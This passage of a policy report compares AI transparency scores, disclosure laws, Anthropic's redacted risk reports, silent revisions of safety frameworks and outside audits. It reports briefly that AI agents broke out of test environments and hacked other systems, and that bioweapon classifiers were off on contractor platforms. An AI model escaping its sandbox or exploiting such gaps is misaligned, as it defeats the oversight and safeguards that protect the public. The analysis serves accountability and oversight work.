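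Two of the three FMTI points come from the five indicators for mitigations in the model, and both are debatable. One is for listing the post-training measures. The list should be complete, and the company doesn't state whether refusal training was its only such measure. The other is for showing the measures' effect, but the drop from 12 to 2 percent includes the effect of the filter, which isn't a post-training measure. The FMTI team would probably still award both points, because it accepted a loose list from Anthropic and accepted combined results from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The third point is a downstream one, for the filter. The company gets no points for mapping measures to risks, because "harmful" doesn't name a risk. It also gets none for reproducibility, because it kept its prompts private, or for theft prevention, which it doesn't mention.

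The 12 and the 2 barely matter on the openness checklist. The company has released no data, code or weights, and it can get at most half a mark, for a card that gives partial insight into fine-tuning and evaluation. In practice, the maintainers wouldn't list the model at all unless the company called it open. The checklist's data dimensions cover training data, so publishing the refusal examples would help the score, while publishing the test prompts would do little.

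The company's Atlas score depends on the labels the three judges choose. If they label every relevant item "detailed", the company earns 9 points (4 for risk mitigations, 4 for disallowed content and 1 for refusals). If they label every item "mentioned", and that label is worth half, it earns 4.5. A two-sentence disclosure without a method or a definition of harm deserves the lower score. Releasing the prompts and explaining the test might raise the score towards 9.

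FLI's reviewers do not score this disclosure separately. They could treat it as evidence of how the company handles risk, but they would also consider the model's public benchmark results and whether it had been involved in serious incidents. A company could do well on both without disclosing anything.

Suppose the figure is wrong, and the measures reduced harmful answers only from 12 to 10 percent. The first three scores would stay the same, because the scorers read documents and don't run the model. FLI's grade might fall if the problem showed up in outside benchmarks. However, FLI accepts companies' official reports as truthful, which it describes as a significant limitation.

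Even if the figure is true, none of the four schemes requires a developer to show how much of the reduction came from refusal training and how much from the filter.

### Do high scores go with strong safeguards?

Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 FMTI and FLI's July 2026 index:

| Company | FMTI total | FMTI model mitigations (of 5) | FLI information sharing | FLI current harms | FLI overall (of 4.3) |
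|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | B+ | B− | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | B− | C | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 4 | B− | C | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | D− | D− | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 0 | D+ | D− | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | D | C− | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | D− | F | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | D | F | 0.65 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With d as the difference between a company's two ranks and n as the number of companies, it is

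ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the FMTI total and FLI's overall score, Σd² is 18 and n is 8, so ρ is about 0.79. Most of this apparently strong agreement comes from the gap between the top three companies and the other five. Among those five, ρ is only 0.2, and DeepSeek ranks first on the FMTI but fourth on FLI's score.

The overall score is also a poor choice for this test because it partly measures disclosure. FLI grades information sharing directly, and its reviewers rely on published documents in most other domains. The grade for current harms depends least on what companies say about themselves, but its correlation with the FMTI total is even higher, at about 0.91. It correlates less strongly, at about 0.71, with the FMTI's five model-mitigation indicators, which should be more relevant to safeguards than the total. Alibaba, for example, scored zero on those five indicators, yet FLI's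 reviewers found its benchmark results stronger than expected and gave it a C− for current harms.

These figures show an association in a small and unusual group of companies. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers on the FMTI, are missing because FLI selects companies with the most capable models. The comparison therefore covers only FMTI scores from 14 to 46 and cannot show whether a company with 95 points has better safeguards than one with 46. Wealth could also produce the association even if transparency has no effect, because a wealthy company can pay for a large safety team that both tests its models and writes about them.

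The dates don't match either. The FMTI scores are for models from May 2025, while FLI's evidence a year later was mainly about their successors, such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Meta had moved from a model that anyone could download to one whose weights it kept private, which changes what safeguards it can use.

A grade for current harms doesn't measure safeguards alone, because it also covers privacy, watermarks and military contracts. A reviewer may mark a company down for these even if its filters are excellent. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak a model come much closer to measuring safeguards. They cover one model from each of four companies that the FMTI team also scored, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cost far more to jailbreak than Google's and xAI's.

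The FMTI total only partly matches this grouping, because Google scored higher than OpenAI. The model-mitigation indicators separate the two pairs correctly, with four points each for Anthropic and OpenAI, two for Google and none for xAI. That is mildly encouraging for the narrower score, but someone picking two of the four companies at random would choose the right pair one time in six. The jailbreak tests also used models released long after the ones in the FMTI.

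### Safetywashing, and what disclosure makes possible

Safetywashing means making a product or company look safer than the evidence supports. One of FLI's reviewers applied the term to companies that present their product as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A transparency score can contribute to safetywashing, because a company with 95 points could truthfully advertise the number and many customers would take it for a safety rating.

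Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe the same mechanism for openness. A company releases a model's weights, the part outsiders find hardest to interpret, calls the model open source and is praised for openness. They propose publishing each judgement separately with its evidence, so that one easy item can't stand in for the rest. They criticised the first FMTI for not opening its individual data points to challenge. The 2025 edition largely answers that criticism by publishing a justification for every score.

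Published commitments have a similar weakness. FLI's reviewers found that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said about safety didn't match their companies' conduct, and FLI concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. If so, a score that gives points for commitments partly measures how companies present themselves.

The main counterargument is that systems are safer when their developers disclose the training and fine-tuning data, because researchers and professional auditors can examine them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse make this argument, and their best example comes from image generators. Researchers found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes in LAION, a large collection of images and captions, which they could search only because it was public. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest that these audits may be why developers of image generators often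 chose licences that forbid harmful uses. This is a guess about motives, and they also offer another explanation, that copyright violations are easier to prove with images.

Disclosure also helps outsiders notice when a company weakens its commitments. Anthropic has the highest grade for information sharing in FLI's index, but FLI's reviewers sharply criticised it for weakening its commitment to pause development. They could do so because Anthropic had published both the old and new frameworks. An index that penalised companies more for weakening a public commitment than for never making one would give them a reason to promise less. FLI's reviewers seem to have avoided this, since the companies with no framework got the lowest grades.

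The argument for disclosure supports a high score more strongly when a company has released data, code, prompts or weights, because outsiders can use these to run their own tests. If the company has published only a paragraph about its refusal training, they can only decide whether to believe it. No company earned the FMTI's point for making its mitigation tests reproducible, so companies now earn their scores mostly for the kind of disclosure that helps outside testing least.

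Some outside testing needs no disclosure. FAR.AI could attack Fable 5, and Jordan could count Opus 5's refusals, by sending prompts to the product. They couldn't switch off the developer's filters across a whole product, compare the model with a version that had never learned to refuse, or look through the refusal examples for the cause of a strange result. Those tests require the developer to hand over materials or give researchers special access, and how much it has written about its safeguards makes little difference.

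## Legal duties to disclose, and independent checks

Several governments can now require developers to publish information about their safeguards, whereas a scoring scheme can only reward them for doing so. Some of these governments are also entitled to documents that the public never sees.

### What developers must disclose, and to whom

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they apply mitigations to catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators to assess whether those mitigations work. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps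 they took to follow their framework.

These duties do not require a developer to publish results with and without a mitigation, so a transparency report could comply without giving any attack success rates. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The duties do not cover needless refusals or a model's answers to someone who is thinking about suicide.

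The European Union asks for more detail but keeps most of it private. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under its AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on sale in Europe. The report must describe every safety mitigation, how it meets the Code's standard, and its limitations. Signatories must also test whether mitigations work as planned and how far people can get around them, including by jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Unlike the FMTI's five model indicators, the Code counts filtering training data as a mitigation.

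| Disclosure | What it contains | When | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework | How the developer applies mitigations and has outsiders assess them | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| California: transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' role | By each release | The public |
| California: internal-use summary | Catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
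| California: incident report | Critical safety incidents | Usually within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| EU: framework | Planned mitigations for each level of risk | When adopted and updated | AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| EU: model report | All safety mitigations, their limits and test evidence | By release in the EU | AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
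| New York: framework | The developer's approach to safety | From 2027 | The public |
| New York: incident report | Critical safety incidents | From 2027, within 72 hours | The state |

The Code requires companies to publish a summary only "where needed" to assess or reduce large-scale risks, which leaves them some discretion. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California's law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot get these confidential documents by requesting them.

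New York's RAISE Act applies to developers above the same revenue threshold, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them.

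### The first year

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, describes the logic of SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. The report came out ten months after the law took effect, yet it still treats some basic choices as open. California has to settle which companies such rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also needs a stronger system for evaluating models. (One of the 13 now works at the office that receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic.)

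In the advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

An early dispute began outside government in February 2026, when a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI told Fortune that it had complied, and read the requirement as applying only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Because the law holds companies to their own commitments, a company can comply more easily if its commitments are vague.

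Europe has moved further towards formal enforcement. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation seems warranted, but if disclosing incidents triggers investigations, regulators will also need to penalise companies that conceal them.

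### What a redacted report reveals

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months in its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each report is supposed to cover the mitigations in place, their effectiveness and the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much a company can disclose or withhold in such a report.

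The most serious disclosure concerns the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding a suspicious conversation later required going back to the raw transcripts.

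The classifiers were part of the ASL-3 safeguards, whose test results helped earn Anthropic the FMTI's point for showing that its mitigations work. Those results may well have been accurate for the product Anthropic tested, but a reader of the Claude 4 documents could not have known that the classifiers were off elsewhere.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

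The sample of 30 transcripts was small. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time. This matters because Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The search also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises harmful requests. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and it now thinks it more likely that other gaps exist.

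Anthropic didn't have to tell the public most of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

The policy gives four reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and try to justify it briefly, though it warns that many of these justifications will be "very high-level". SB 53 also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but requires the developer to describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

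The security argument for secrecy is strongest while a weakness is still unfixed. If Anthropic had published the gap in March 2026, it would have told attackers where to apply for work. Publishing it after the repair is much less risky and may prompt other developers to look for the same fault, which is one of the reasons Anthropic gives for doing so. Delay doesn't remove the risk in every case, since a list of prompts that get past a filter may stay useful to attackers for years.

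Anthropic explained in another risk report that it redacts text when publishing it would make misuse more likely, or when it would reveal proprietary information without enough public benefit to justify that. The second reason, commercial secrecy, protects the company more than the public. If a redacted passage has only a vague label, readers can't tell which reason applies or judge whether the company weighed the public benefit fairly.

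Anthropic withheld one incident from the August report completely. It had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft section on misalignment left out or misrepresented anything. In a review that took 24 minutes to write, the model called the section candid overall, but ranked the missing incident among the most informative about how well aligned the models are, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, as the model acknowledged in its review. Still, Anthropic published the criticism, so outsiders at least know that an incident was withheld.

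The policy requires a full external review of a report only if its redactions leave outside readers unable to judge its conclusions and it covers a model that can replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's own leadership and oversight bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also demand a review, but had not done so when The Next Web's article appeared.

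### Changes that developers don't announce

Developers also revise their safety frameworks, and a commitment is worth less if the developer can weaken it without anyone noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. It collected the public versions of frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 Seoul summit, along with each developer's own account of its changes. It traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

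A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Suppose, for example, that a framework promises that outside experts "will" test the company's filters before each release, and the next version promises only that they "may". The change is announced if the company explains that outside testing is now optional. It is partly announced if the company mentions only a "revised approach to outside testing", and silent if the company's account doesn't mention it at all. Zhu calculates two rates:

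- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

On the strict measure, 64 percent of the changes were silent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 59 to 69. On the lenient measure, 30 percent were. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. That difference is consistent with companies preferring to advertise good news, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything. A busy employee writing a changelog might list the new commitments and forget the old ones.

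Developers differ in how they disclose revisions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In nine cases across the collection, a developer replaced a file with a changed text under the same label or web address. Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, alongside recent versions of its policy. Zhu checked one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all visible in the redline. Under the strict measure, a reader with only the company's written summaries would have missed two of the five.

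The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Dividing one commitment into three can raise the silent rate, because companies tend to describe changes in broad groups. A system built on Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu corrected it without a second human coder. Repeated runs agreed closely on which changes were material but less closely on whether the company had announced them. Most of Zhu's corrections to the announcement codes moved a change from silent to partly announced, which lowers the lenient rate and leaves the strict rate unchanged. Zhu also reports commitments about mitigations separately from those about testing and evidence, so 64 percent is not a figure for mitigations.

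Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires a company to list what changed in its framework. SB 53 requires the company to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, and the EU Code requires it to send each update to the AI Office. Zhu gives Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, as an example of the result. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three texts from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the changelog against the originals. Zhu proposes a duty to list every change. A redline would be an easy first step, since any word processor can make one, though readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

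An announced change can matter as much as a silent one. Anthropic's stricter measures for novel chemical and biological weapons once applied to AI that could "significantly help" attackers. Since February the company has changed the threshold to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in its August report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. The report has a section on the change, but the change may still have spared the company a stricter set of obligations.

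### Outside reviewers and auditors

METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI systems, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

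For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It had narrower access for the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but full publication still depended on Anthropic choosing not to use that right. METR expects different terms in future. The review also concerned misalignment, so it didn't check Anthropic's account of the missing bioweapon filters.

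METR also tried a broader format for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can use such a statement to tell whether the missing text would have changed the reviewer's conclusions.

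Government institutes can test a model before release, but developers don't have to give the British institute access, as its absence from Anthropic's September launch showed. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Any findings may stay private. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the arrangement. Private testers work under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can strongly influence when such tests happen, what they cover and what gets published.

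Brundage and colleagues propose an alternative, a system of audits modelled partly on financial audits. Auditors would get secure access to confidential material, check the company's claims and publish conclusions without revealing that material. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, and at the top level they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

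Anthropic's filter gap illustrates the difference. An auditor who spent a month attacking the public version of Claude would have found working classifiers. Finding the gap required looking at the contractors' platforms and the settings behind them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies this way because a sound test of one component can support a false conclusion about the whole.

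The proposal would also have audit findings lapse when their assumptions stop being true. A June audit of Fable 5's biology filters would have needed revision by August, when Anthropic loosened the filters. To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. Some of the people behind it work for organisations that assess, certify or insure AI systems, and stand to benefit from a larger market for audits. Companies that pay for their own audits can look for a lenient firm, so the proposal includes an outside body to oversee the auditors.

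Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may be hired a month before they know what standards to apply.
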